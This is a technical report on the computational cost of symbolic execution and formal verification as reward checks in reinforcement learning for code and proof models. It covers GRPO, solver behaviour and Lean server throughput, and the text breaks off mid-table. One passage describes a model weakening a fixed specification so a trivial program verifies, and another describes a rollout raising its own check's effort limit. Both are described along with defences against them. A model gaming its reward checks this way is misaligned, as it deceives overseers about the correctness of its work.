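# The cost of symbolic execution and formal verification as rewards in reinforcement learning

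## What does a reward check do in reinforcement learning, and which exact methods could serve as one?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, and a procedure called the reward check gives each one a numerical score, the reward. The training algorithm then changes the model so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming, where a computer can score outputs without a human judge. To score a program, the reward check usually compiles the code and runs it on test cases. For a formal proof, it runs software that inspects every step.

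Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. Symbolic execution and formal verification, two older families of methods from software engineering, analyze whole sets of inputs at once, so they could in principle give a more trustworthy reward. But they are slower and less predictable than tests, and training needs a very large number of scores.

### The training step

Training repeats a cycle, called a training step, many times. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the algorithm for this cycle. The system draws a batch of problems, and the current model writes several complete answers, or rollouts, to each. The reward check scores every rollout. The system then converts the scores into advantages, numbers that determine how far to push each rollout's probability up or down, and uses them to update the model's parameters.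 The next step starts with the updated model.

A reward check has to score large batches of outputs. The *DAPO* system sampled 16 rollouts for each of 512 problems, or 8,192 outputs per batch. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, also generated 8,192 outputs at a time, then split them into 16 portions of 512 and made one update from each. Training their first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, took 10,400 updates and therefore roughly 5.3 million scores. At a minute per score, a single processor core would need about ten years to compute them.

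"Real time" here means only that the score must arrive before the update that uses it. There is no physical deadline, so a late score only causes waiting. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* that a few slow checks can hold up the rewards of an entire batch while the graphics processors that run the model stand idle. Guo and colleagues said they did little large-scale reinforcement learning on software-engineering tasks because evaluation took a long time. One remedy they proposed was asynchronous evaluation, in which checks run alongside other work, though each score must still arrive before its own update.

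### How scores become updates

Most of the systems in this report use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization. The older algorithm trains a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same problem. If a group of G rollouts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

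A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Take eight rollouts for one problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for an incorrect one, and suppose two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each incorrect one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The update makes the two correct programs more likely and the six others less likely. Other splits of the same group give these values:

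| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.331 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.433 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.331 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – |

The choice of 1 and 0 is a convention. *DAPO* used 1 and −1, which gives the same advantages because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or stretch of the rewards.

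In the first and last rows, all eight programs are right or all eight are wrong, so every reward equals the mean and both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes, and all eight advantages come out as zero. The reward then contributes nothing to the update, even though the trainer has run eight rollouts and eight checks.

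Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a group's update equals the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the difference between two average directions, one that favours the correct rollouts and one that favours the incorrect ones. The multiplier is therefore largest, at 0.5, when the group splits evenly between correct and incorrect rollouts. This is consistent with the remark in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that nearly unanimous groups get larger advantages. A lone success among eight rollouts has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1.00 for a success in an even split, but the multiplier for the whole group is only 0.331.

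Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability p, eight rollouts all succeed or all fail with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is under 1% for a problem solved half the time and about 43% for one solved a tenth of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The *DAPO* system discards such groups and samples further problems until the batch is full. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) derives that sampling one problem until it yields both a success and a failure takes an expected 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 rollouts, each of which needs a check. This number rises steeply as p approaches 0 or 1, and is about 10 at a success rate of 10% and about 100 at 1%.

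Low success rates are normal when the check is formal. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that when an untrained model must write both a program and its proof, nearly every attempt fails and earns the same reward.

### One function, four checks

The following function should return the absolute value of a 32-bit integer:

```
int32 abs(int32 x) {
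    if (x < 0) return -x;
    return x;
}
```

The absolute-value function fails on exactly one input. Signed 32-bit integers run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the smallest has no positive counterpart. Where arithmetic wraps around at the limit, negating that number gives the same number back, so the function returns a negative result. The software vendor Four Js documents this result for its own function. According to DFINITY's documentation, the equivalent function in the Motoko language halts the program on that input.

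**Unit tests** run the program on a list of inputs with expected outputs and return a pass or a fail for each. The faulty program passes a suite with the inputs −5, 0 and 7, and a million random inputs would expose the fault with a probability of about 1 in 4,300. A careful tester would try the boundary value, and a computer could run all 4.3 billion inputs of this small function. With a second 32-bit argument, running every input would be impractical, because the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases would take nearly 600 years at a billion runs per second. Tests are still the usual reward for code. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and recommend compilation and test results as the main reward wherever the code can run. They report that tests take little computation for short programs and much more for repairs to whole repositories.

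**Symbolic execution** takes the program and a property to check, here that the result is never negative. It replaces x with a symbol and follows each branch, recording the condition that leads there. If x is at least 0, the function returns x, so the result can't be negative. If x is below 0, the function returns −x, and the tool uses a solver to search for a 32-bit x that satisfies both x < 0 and −x < 0. The solver returns −2,147,483,648. The full check returns either a concrete failing input, as here, or a report that no path explored contains one.

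The same methods can also generate tests, which give a weaker guarantee. *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating Large Language Models* (Sakharova, Anand and Mezini, 2025) used APPS, a collection of Python problems in which 2,012 of the 5,000 training tasks had a single test. It ran CrossHair, a symbolic-execution tool for Python, to generate an input for every path through a function, and tested the model's programs on these inputs. One input per path would not be enough for the absolute-value function, because −1 and 5 cover both paths and both pass.

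**An SMT-based verifier** such as Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, takes a program together with a specification, a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. A specification consists mainly of preconditions, which callers must meet, and postconditions, which must hold when the program returns. In Dafny the example looks like this, with `int32` as a type that the programmer has declared to have the 32-bit range:

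```
method Abs(x: int32) returns (y: int32)
  ensures 0 <= y
{
  if x < 0 { return -x; } else { return x; }
}
```

Dafny translates the program and its specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all be true for Dafny to accept the program. One is that x ≥ 0 implies 0 ≤ x. Another is that for every x below 0, −x fits in the 32-bit range. Dafny passes the obligations to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, bits and arrays can be satisfied. The solver searches for values that violate each obligation. If none can exist, the obligation holds for every input. The second obligation fails for the smallest 32-bit integer, so Dafny reports an error at `-x`. The programmer can fix the method by adding a precondition that excludes that integer.

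A verdict like this applies to the program as the verifier models it. *Software Specification*, a set of course notes from Instituto Superior Técnico, contains almost the same method with Dafny's ordinary `int` type, which has no upper or lower limit. That version is correct because every value of that type has a negation, but the proof would not cover a translation to 32-bit integers.

**A proof assistant** such as Lean takes a formal statement and a proof of it, and checks that each step follows. The statement could be that the function returns a non-negative result for every 32-bit integer except the smallest. Lean's library includes fixed-width integers, and the same flaw would appear in its 8-bit type at −128, the smallest value. If a model omitted the exception, no proof would pass, but Lean would not normally report the number that fails. According to Milikic and colleagues, its feedback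 consists of a verdict, error messages and goal states, which list the current assumptions and what remains to be proved.

A rejection by Lean therefore shows only that the proof failed, and the statement may still be true. Milikic and colleagues give the example of a true theorem, that x = 5 whenever 3/2/3 = x/10. One attempted proof first establishes that 3/2/3 equals 1/2, then tries to replace 3/2/3 with 1/2 in the assumption. Lean returns an error because it cannot find the pattern to replace, and the rollout receives no reward.

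### What a verdict covers

Symbolic execution, Dafny and Lean are exact in the sense that they accept an output through logical reasoning rather than a sample or a guess. Training still has to turn their responses into a reward, and two kinds of error can occur. A false positive is an incorrect output that the check accepts, such as the incorrect absolute-value function that passes three tests. A false negative is a correct output that the check rejects or leaves unrewarded.

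Exact tools can easily produce false negatives. A University of Maryland course file on Dafny gives the example of a method that finds the smallest element of an array. The first version fails only on the empty array, and adding a precondition that the array has at least one element fixes this. Dafny still rejects the corrected code because it can't prove the postcondition without a loop invariant, a statement that stays true through every pass of the loop. This rejection is a false negative if the task was to write a working program, but not if the task was to write a program with its proof, because the proof is incomplete.

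Timeouts are another source of false negatives. When a check reaches its time limit, the system stops it without determining whether the output is correct. If the trainer records a timeout as 0, a correct output can receive the same reward as one proven wrong.

Acceptances also differ in how many inputs they cover. Dafny's proof for the repaired method covers every input that meets the precondition. A bounded check covers every input only up to some limit, such as all arrays of up to ten elements or all runs with at most ten passes through a loop. Symbolic execution covers the absolute-value function completely because the function has just two paths. If a program applies that function to each element of an array, every additional element doubles the number of sign patterns, and the tool normally has to stop at some length. A program that passes this check for lengths up to ten may still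 fail at eleven, though the check is much stronger evidence than ten passing tests.

Even a proof over all inputs does not protect against an incomplete specification. The postcondition in the method above requires only that the result is not negative, so Dafny would correctly accept a method that always returns 0. For a reward, that acceptance is a false positive. Lecture material from the University of Porto adds two clauses, that y equals x when x is at least 0 and that y equals −x when x is below 0, which together allow only one result for each input. The official Dafny guide likewise states that a proof shows the code matches the annotations, assuming that the annotations are correct.

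Such gaps are easy to overlook in longer specifications. Ma and colleagues present a search method that must return the position i of a value x in an array, or the array's length if x is absent. Their specification has three postconditions: i lies between 0 and the length; if i is less than the length, the element at i equals x; and no element before i equals x. Without the third, a program could verify by always returning the length, without searching. A model allowed to edit the specification could delete that postcondition or add a precondition that excludes the difficult inputs. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the specification in advance and compare it with the one in the submitted program. A program that verifies only after such a change scores below a partial attempt that leaves the specification unchanged.

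## Why are symbolic execution and formal verification slow?

Most exact checks pass logical formulas to a solver, so their running time depends on how many formulas the program produces and how hard each one is to solve. Both can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

### From branches to paths

Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques*, introduce symbolic execution with a C function like this one:

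```
void foobar(int a, int b) {
    int x = 1, y = 0;
    if (a != 0) {
        y = 3 + x;
        if (b == 0)
            x = 2 * (a + b);
    }
    assert(x - y != 0);
}
```

The assertion on the last line should hold for every a and b. For each path, the tool keeps the current value of each variable in terms of a and b, along with the branch conditions recorded so far, which together form the path condition. At the first branch, the tool uses the solver to find out whether a can be nonzero and whether it can be zero. Both are possible, so it copies its record and adds a ≠ 0 to one copy and a = 0 to the other. The second branch splits the a ≠ 0 copy again, which leaves three paths:

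| Path condition | x | y | Can x − y be 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1 | 0 | No, it is 1 |
| a ≠ 0 and b ≠ 0 | 1 | 4 | No, it is −3 |
| a ≠ 0 and b = 0 | 2(a + b) | 4 | Only if 2(a + b) = 4 |

For the last path, the solver looks for values that satisfy both the path condition and 2(a + b) − 4 = 0, and returns a = 2, b = 0. If 32-bit arithmetic wraps around, a = −2,147,483,646 also violates the assertion, because doubling it gives 4. The check takes five queries, two at each branch and one at the assertion.

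Symbolic execution becomes slow when branches follow one another. Suppose a program applies the absolute-value function to each of 20 array elements and adds up the results, and we want to check that the total is never negative. If every element lies between −1,000 and 1,000, the total can't overflow and the property is true. The number of sign patterns doubles with every element, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths. At one 10-millisecond query per path, the check takes about 2.9 hours. A batch of 8,192 such programs would occupy one processor core for 2.7 years. These estimates are low because they leave out the queries at the branches.

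Rejecting an incorrect program can take much less time than accepting a correct one, because the tool may stop at the first path with a failing input. It has to finish every path before it can accept a program.

### Loops, memory and library calls

Real programs produce paths in less obvious ways. In *KLEE*, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler (2008) introduced what became one of the best-known symbolic-execution tools. It analyzes C programs compiled to the intermediate language of LLVM, a compiler framework. They ran KLEE on the 89 GNU Coreutils, everyday Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. With one gigabyte of memory, KLEE held an average of 51,385 unfinished paths per command at its peak.

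In runs of about an hour per command, KLEE generated tests that covered 90.9% of a command's lines on average, compared with 68.4% for the developers' own tests. But a line counts as covered once any path reaches it, so a run can cover most lines and still leave a vast number of paths unexplored. The result supports using KLEE to generate tests for a reward check, but a run that ends before finishing all paths can't show that a program is correct.

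Loops are a major source of paths because each iteration can either continue the loop or exit it. Baldoni and colleagues describe a loop that reads a new number each time and stops when the number is zero or negative. For every k, there is a path on which the first k numbers are positive and the next is not, so there are infinitely many paths. Li, Meng and Duck (2025), in *Large Language Model powered Symbolic Execution*, note that KLEE avoids this by limiting the number of iterations, which leaves some paths unexplored.

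A loop with a finite limit can be almost as bad as one without a limit. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines code that reads TIFF image files. The number of entries in a file's directory is stored in the file as a 16-bit number, so symbolic execution may have to consider any count up to 65,535 before it reaches the code after the loop.

Memory adds further cases because KLEE copies the current state once for each object a pointer could refer to. KLEE also requires every object to have a definite size. The TIFF code allocates a buffer whose size is the product of several numbers from the file, and many symbolic-execution tools would either pick one concrete size or abandon the path.

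A single call to a library function can add many branches. The TIFF code uses a comparison function to check whether the file begins with "II" or "MM", and that function examines one byte at a time, so the tool forks at each possible mismatch. Calls to the operating system are harder to handle because their code lies outside the program. Cadar and colleagues wrote about 2,500 lines of C to imitate roughly 40 system calls. In their imitation file system, opening a file with an unknown name creates one path for each of the N files and another for failure. A tool can instead run an outside function on concrete values, which is quick but leaves the function's behaviour on other values unexplored.

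### Why solver time is hard to predict

Before optimization, KLEE spent 92% of its time in the solver. In five-minute runs, it sent the solver an average of 13,717 queries, which took 281 seconds, or about 20 milliseconds each. Cadar and colleagues made KLEE drop irrelevant conditions and reuse earlier answers. For example, when the known conditions are i < j, j < 20 and k > 0, a query about whether i can equal 20 doesn't need the condition on k. These changes reduced the same work to 699 queries and cut the running time from 300 seconds to 20. The solver still accounted for 41% of that time.

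Query times vary widely between programs, so an average of 20 milliseconds can't be assumed for other programs. Zhu and colleagues ran KLEE with a different solver on 32 open-source programs, for up to 12 hours each. The average time per query was 1.5 milliseconds for `flex`, more than three minutes for `gzip`, and 18.3 seconds across all 32 programs.

Symbolic execution and formal verification are slow partly because of how solvers handle fixed-width integers. Solvers commonly use bit-blasting, which translates each operation into a Boolean circuit, and then search for values that make the whole formula true. The circuit for addition grows in proportion to the number of bits, while a circuit for schoolbook long multiplication grows with the square of that number, from 1,024 one-bit products for 32-bit numbers to 4,096 for 64-bit numbers.

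The search is the harder part. Cadar and colleagues describe the logic of KLEE's queries as NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time on the worst formulas. Multiplication can make a formula hard to solve. If a formula requires the product of two unknown numbers greater than 1 to equal a given 2,048-bit number, the solver has to factor that number, and RSA encryption relies on this being infeasible.

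Larger widths make the worst case harder. Kovásznai, Fröhlich and Biere proved in *On the Complexity of Fixed-Size Bit-Vector Logics with Binary Encoded Bit-Width* that the problem becomes NExpTime-complete, a much harder class, when a formula can state its widths as ordinary numerals. A short formula can then describe an enormous circuit. Their slides *Efficiently Solving Bit-Vector Problems Using Model Checkers* give a 225-byte formula over million-bit numbers that expands to 843 megabytes. Most program variables have 32 or 64 bits, so this extreme is rare in practice. Quantifiers, such as "for every position before i", are common in specifications and also make the worst case harder. *On the Complexity of the Quantified Bit-Vector Arithmetic with Binary Encoding* (2016) cites proofs that quantifiers make the problem PSPACE-complete even without very large widths.

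Worst-case results don't show which everyday formulas will be slow. Experience with Alive2, a checker for compiler optimizations, is more informative. Alive2 compares a function before and after an optimization, both in LLVM's intermediate language. It checks that the new version gives the same result wherever the original result is well defined, and that it adds no undefined behaviour, such as division by zero. It encodes both functions in formulas whose solutions are inputs that violate either condition, then passes the formulas to the SMT solver Z3. If no solution exists, Alive2 accepts the optimization.

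Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, gave Alive2 two hours for each of 30 correct optimizations without loops. They had chosen 15 that Alive2 could prove within ten seconds and 15 that it could not. It proved each of the first 15 in under a second. Of the other 15, it proved five, with a median time of 941 seconds, and timed out on ten. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of each, the overall timeout rate of one third does not estimate Alive2's usual failure rate.

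The hard examples combined multiplication or division, preconditions that depended on one another, and widths such as 32 or 64 bits. Long functions add to the difficulty because Alive2 encodes each function whole rather than in smaller parts. The solver can also fail on a short formula. Alive2 failed to prove within two hours that (x / y) × y is never greater than x for 32-bit unsigned integers, although this is true because integer division rounds down. With 8-bit numbers, a computer could try all 65,280 pairs with a nonzero y.

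Longer time limits may help only slightly. Liao and colleagues cite the original evaluation of Alive2, in which raising the limit from one minute to five produced less than 5% more results.

Incorrect optimizations were easier for Alive2. Liao and colleagues tested 30 of them, again half easy and half hard, and Alive2 found a failing input for 29, with a median time of about 0.1 seconds. The solver needs only one failing input to reject an optimization, but it has to rule out all failing inputs to accept one. This suggests that a reward check may time out more often on correct outputs than on incorrect ones.

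### What undecidability does and does not imply

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Henry Rice later extended the result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. A checker for such a property that handles arbitrary programs must therefore run forever, give up or return a wrong answer on some of them.

No time limit, however generous, would be long enough for all programs, so a trainer can't eliminate timeouts just by waiting longer.

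Undecidability requires something without a limit, such as a loop that can run any number of times or integers of any size. For unlimited integers like Dafny's `int`, no algorithm can decide every statement once multiplication is allowed. Alive2 timed out on the division example only because of the time required, since two 32-bit numbers have finitely many combinations and trying them all would eventually settle the question. Undecidability also doesn't imply that most programs are hard to check, or that any particular program is beyond proof.

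The theory guarantees only that no general checker can avoid timeouts on every possible program, so the proportion of checks that time out has to be measured for each set of tasks.

### Three ways to limit the work

Verification tools limit the computation they need by restricting what they check or by requiring help from the program's author, which in reinforcement learning is usually the model.

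| Approach | Extra material the author supplies | What an acceptance covers | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded loops (Alive2) | None | Runs up to a chosen number of iterations | Large solver queries that grow with the bound |
| Contracts and invariants (Dafny, Verus) | Preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants | Every input that meets the precondition | Solver queries for each part of the program |
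| Written proofs (Lean) | A proof of the whole claim | Every input the theorem mentions | Finding the proof |

Alive2 bounds each loop by replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body, a step known as unrolling. More copies cover more iterations but may make the resulting formula too hard to solve.

In *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 rewrote 149 loops to process eight array elements per iteration. Tests on random inputs found no fault in 125 of the rewritten programs. Alive2 then proved 57 of these correct up to the unrolling limit, found 37 to be wrong, and gave no verdict on 31 because of timeouts, memory limits or unsupported operations. Of the 57 proofs, 31 succeeded only after Taneja and colleagues simplified the problem for Alive2. They also assumed that the original loop's number of iterations was a multiple of eight, so the proofs don't cover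 any elements left over at the end of an array.

**Contracts and loop invariants.** Dafny and Verus, a similar verifier for Rust, avoid following each path separately. The programmer gives every function a contract of preconditions and postconditions. The verifier checks each function against its contract once, then relies only on that contract when checking code that calls the function. Similarly, a loop invariant lets the verifier check a loop's body once instead of once per iteration.

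In the program that adds 20 absolute values, the contract could state that an input between −1,000 and 1,000 gives a result between 0 and 1,000. The invariant could state that after i elements the total is between 0 and 1,000 × i. The verifier must then prove that the invariant holds at the start, when the total is 0, that adding an element preserves it, and that it implies a non-negative total at the end. The verifier proves these few obligations instead of checking more than a million paths. The same proof covers any array of up to 2,147,483 elements. With more elements, the total could exceed the maximum value of a signed 32-bit integer.

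To verify a loop, someone has to find an invariant. Li and colleagues point out that automatic methods may work only for simple loops, and the general problem is either computationally hard or undecidable. An invariant that is true but too weak leads to the same kind of rejection as a missing one. Even with a good invariant, the solver can run out of time on a proof obligation that involves multiplication or quantifiers.

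**Writing the proof.** With Lean, the model can supply the reasoning that a solver would otherwise have to find. In Trivet, a system built by Liao and colleagues, an ordinary program sets out the structure of a proof, GPT-5.5 fills in the missing parts, and Lean checks the result.

One of their examples is a loop that divides by repeated subtraction. It starts with x = n / a, rounded down, and a counter q = 0. While x is at least b, it subtracts b from x and adds 1 to q. The optimized version computes n / (a × b) directly. If a and b are both 1, the loop can run about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ times with 64-bit numbers, so unrolling can cover only a tiny fraction of cases. The proof uses this invariant, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

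q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋

At the start, q is 0 and the equation follows from a standard rule about repeated division. Each iteration raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1, so the sum stays the same. When the loop ends, x is smaller than b, so ⌊x / b⌋ is 0 and q is the correct answer. Lean can check this argument without running or unrolling the loop.

Trivet proved all 15 hard optimizations, including the ten on which Alive2 had timed out, in 207 to 1,257 seconds each. On the 15 easy ones, its median was 463 seconds, compared with less than a second for Alive2. A solver like Alive2 is much faster when it succeeds, so written proofs like Trivet's are most useful for optimizations that the solver fails to verify.

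### Checking a proof and finding one

Those times include GPT-5.5's search for a proof. Liao and colleagues timed the two stages separately for incorrect optimizations, where GPT-5.5 only had to propose a failing input. Out of an average of 61 seconds, the proposal took 47 and the certification in Lean took 14. In reinforcement learning, the rollout is itself the proposed proof, so most of the search happens while the model generates its answer, and the reward check only has to do the verification.

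Checking a proof usually takes less computation than finding one because a finished proof already specifies every step. Lean's kernel, the small core program that ultimately accepts or rejects a proof, only confirms that each step follows from a fixed set of rules. Finding a proof requires choosing among many possible steps each time. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences, and most don't produce a proof. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large primes in an instant but may never recover them from the product.

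People and models, however, usually write Lean proofs using tactics, short commands that construct the elementary steps the kernel checks. Some tactics do one definite thing, such as replacing a term with an equal one. Others search: `simp` repeatedly applies simplification rules from a library, `nlinarith` multiplies known inequalities together to try to derive a contradiction, and `bv_decide` passes statements about fixed-width integers to a solver. A one-line proof can therefore start a long computation before the kernel has anything to check. The kernel can also be slow if a proof step requires it to evaluate a large expression.

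Lean's `maxHeartbeats` setting limits this work by stopping a computation after a set amount of effort. Liao and colleagues allowed GPT-5.5 to raise the limit when necessary. That is reasonable for a single difficult proof, but in training it would let each rollout influence how long its own reward check takes. A time limit set outside the proof file would prevent this.

### Attempts to speed up symbolic execution

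*Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, still ranks the number of paths and the difficulty of solving constraints as the most pressing problems. Many remedies for one make the other worse or reduce coverage. Baldoni and colleagues describe methods that summarize a whole loop in one formula. Early versions handled only loops that changed their variables by a fixed amount, and some later ones add quantifiers, which may make the formula much harder to solve.

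Another approach, concolic execution, runs the program on an ordinary input while recording the conditions at each branch. The tool then reverses one condition and uses the solver to find an input for a different path. This saves queries, because the ordinary run already shows which branches are possible. However, the tool may miss paths whose conditions depend on code it can't analyze, and the new input sometimes follows a different path from the intended one. Baldoni and colleagues cite one study in which this happened more than 60% of the time.

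Symbolon, by Zhu and colleagues, instead uses a language model to rewrite the program before KLEE analyzes it. In the TIFF example, it replaces the byte-by-byte comparison with a simple choice between a valid and an invalid file. It limits the directory loop to 23 iterations, the most entries that fit in a 300-byte test file. It also sets the buffer size to a constant and removes a diagnostic message. With these changes, KLEE's tests reached 1,660 lines in a one-hour run, up from 1,251.

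Across 32 programs and 16 search strategies, with 12 hours per run, line coverage rose by an average factor of 3.69. Zhu and colleagues also report 29.2 times less memory and 123 times less solver time per query. These two figures average each program's improvement, so a few very large gains raise them. Average peak memory fell from 18.9 to 6.7 gigabytes, a factor of 2.8, and average solver time per query fell from 18.3 to 1.2 seconds, a factor of about 15. Queries became slower for three programs, including `jq`, where the average rose from 27 milliseconds to 1.2 seconds. In a smaller experiment with CrossHair, the Python tool, coverage rose from 141 to 393 lines across two projects.

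The rewritten program may behave differently from the original, so Zhu and colleagues run every generated test on the original program to confirm that any failure is real. Passing all the tests doesn't prove that the program is correct, because the rewriting may have removed inputs that would make it fail. Symbolon can help produce better tests for a reward, but it can't replace an exact check of correctness.

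Symbolon's cost also suits long analyses of a single program better than training. Rewriting one of the 32 programs took an average of 21 minutes and $11.58 in model fees. Symbolon's library of rewriting techniques was first built from 2,416 competition programs, which averaged about 50 lines and so were closer to typical rollouts. This cost $0.34 per program. At that price, processing every program in a batch of 8,192 individually would cost nearly $2,800. Applying the finished library to short programs might cost less, but Zhu and colleagues did not measure this.

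## How much of a training step does verification take, and can better engineering remove the delay?

In a simple training system, generation, scoring and the update happen one after another, so the length of a training step is a sum:

T_step = T_generate + T_score + T_update

In measurements published in October 2026, Milikic and colleagues at EPFL found that scoring proofs with Lean took about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second training step, or 40%. Generation and the update together took the other 630 seconds or so. They were training a model with eight billion parameters to write proofs, using eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs) and 64 Lean workers, processes that each check one proof at a time. Each step produced eight attempts at each of 128 problems, or 1,024 proofs, and each check had a limit of 60 seconds.

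One pass through the training problems took about 170 steps and 50 hours, so generation and updates were paused for roughly 20 of those hours while Lean finished. Instant verification would shorten each step to 630 seconds. Doubling the speed of verification would save 210 seconds per step, or 20%.

### The limit set by the slowest check

Adding workers shortens scoring only up to a point. If check i takes c_i seconds and there are W workers, then

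T_score ≥ max( (c₁ + … + c_n) / W, largest c_i )

The first term is the total work divided evenly among the workers. The second is the slowest single check, which matters because workers can't normally split one proof between them. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) notes that its Lean checking process never uses more than one processor core.

Suppose 1,024 checks take one second each. On 64 workers, scoring takes 16 seconds. If one check takes 60 seconds, the average work per worker rises by less than a second, but scoring now takes at least 60 seconds, and most workers are idle for most of that time. Doubling the number of workers wouldn't bring scoring below 60 seconds.

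The same bound applies to symbolic execution. If a batch contains one program that KLEE analyzes for an hour, scoring the batch takes at least an hour, no matter how many processors are used.

If the workers share a queue and each takes a new proof as soon as it is free, the scoring time comes fairly close to the bound. The last check to finish must start by the time all the other work would have been done if divided evenly, so scoring takes at most the sum of the two terms. In the example, scoring takes between 60 and 76 seconds, depending on when the slow check starts.

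In the EPFL figures, scoring took 420 seconds even though no single attempt could run for more than 60. Either the total work was very large or many workers were idle.

A second measurement by Milikic and colleagues helps to distinguish these explanations. When they lowered the limit to 13 seconds, which impaired learning somewhat, scoring took about 90 seconds. In that time, 64 workers can do at most 5,760 seconds of checking, so at most 443 proofs can have reached the 13-second limit. If all 443 had run for another 47 seconds under the longer limit, the total would have been about 26,600 seconds, or 415 seconds per worker. The workers could therefore have been busy for the whole 420 seconds only if about 43% of the proofs had run for essentially the full minute. Only 3.5% timed out in a sample of 24,576 rollouts, so many workers must have been idle for much of the scoring time.

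The number of workers also had little effect. In a separate test, going from 32 to 64 workers raised throughput by 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%. If throughput had grown in proportion to the number of workers, the gains would have been 100% and 50%. If part of the scoring time is fixed and the rest halves when the number of workers doubles, a 15% gain means that about 85% of the time at 64 workers was fixed. Milikic and colleagues say the result is consistent with the slowest checks determining how long each batch takes.

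A single 60-second check can't account for 420 seconds, so slow checks probably ran one after another. The system may have assigned 16 proofs to each worker in advance and given one worker several slow ones, or it may have waited for one group of proofs to finish before starting the next. In a separate speed comparison, the EPFL system processed proofs in groups of 256 and gave each timed-out proof a second attempt. If training used similar rules, better scheduling might shorten scoring even with the same 64 workers.

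### Keeping the library loaded

Most Lean proofs begin by importing Mathlib, a community library with more than 250,000 theorems. A new Lean process has to load the library before it can check even a one-line proof. *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies this import as the main bottleneck in verification and reports that reusing a loaded copy saved about ten seconds per check.

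Kimina Lean Server, which Dos Santos and colleagues built for reinforcement learning, keeps a pool of Lean processes running, one per core. It splits each submission into a header (the imports) and a body (the theorem and proof). If an idle process has already loaded the same header, the server sends it only the body. The server keeps headers in memory and discards the least recently used one when it needs space.

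For 9,419 proofs on 64 cores, this reuse cut the total time from 15 minutes 28 seconds to 7 minutes 56 seconds, or from 6.3 to 3.2 seconds of worker time per proof. The other system, which saved ten seconds, used different hardware and software, but loading the library accounted for a large share of the work in both.

More cores helped as well, with diminishing returns:

| Cores | Time for 9,419 proofs | Worker time per proof |
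|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42 min 40 s | 2.2 s |
| 16 | 21 min 48 s | 2.2 s |
| 32 | 11 min 33 s | 2.4 s |
| 64 | 7 min 56 s | 3.2 s |

Going from 8 to 32 cores made the server 3.7 times as fast, but going from 32 to 64 made it only 1.5 times as fast. Worker time per proof rose, which suggests that the processes slowed one another down or that some were idle near the end.

Dos Santos and colleagues timed only complete proofs that Lean accepts. A model in training also produces failed and half-finished attempts, some of which make Lean search for a long time, so reward checks probably take longer than these measurements suggest. Still, the server worked in practice as the verifier for training the Kimina-Prover models.

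### Separating one rollout from the next

Reusing a process risks letting one rollout affect another. A Lean file can define new commands, change settings or use up memory. If these effects persist, the verdict on the next proof may depend on which proof came before it. A crash can also interrupt other checks. Training would then reward or penalize a model for something another rollout did.

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Axiom Lean Engine, a cloud service from the company Axiom Math that keeps Mathlib loaded but runs each request in its own restricted process. A request can't write to the file system or use the network, and its changes disappear when it ends. The service queues requests when many arrive at once and adds machines when demand stays high.

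To measure how much this isolation slows checking, Xin and colleagues ran the same 5,000 competition-mathematics proofs through AXLE, Kimina Lean Server and a baseline that restarted Lean for every proof. Each system ran on a cloud machine with eight virtual cores, checked eight proofs at a time and had a limit of 150 seconds per proof. The table gives the median time per check and the 90th-percentile time, within which 90% of checks finished.

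| System | Median | 90th percentile | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
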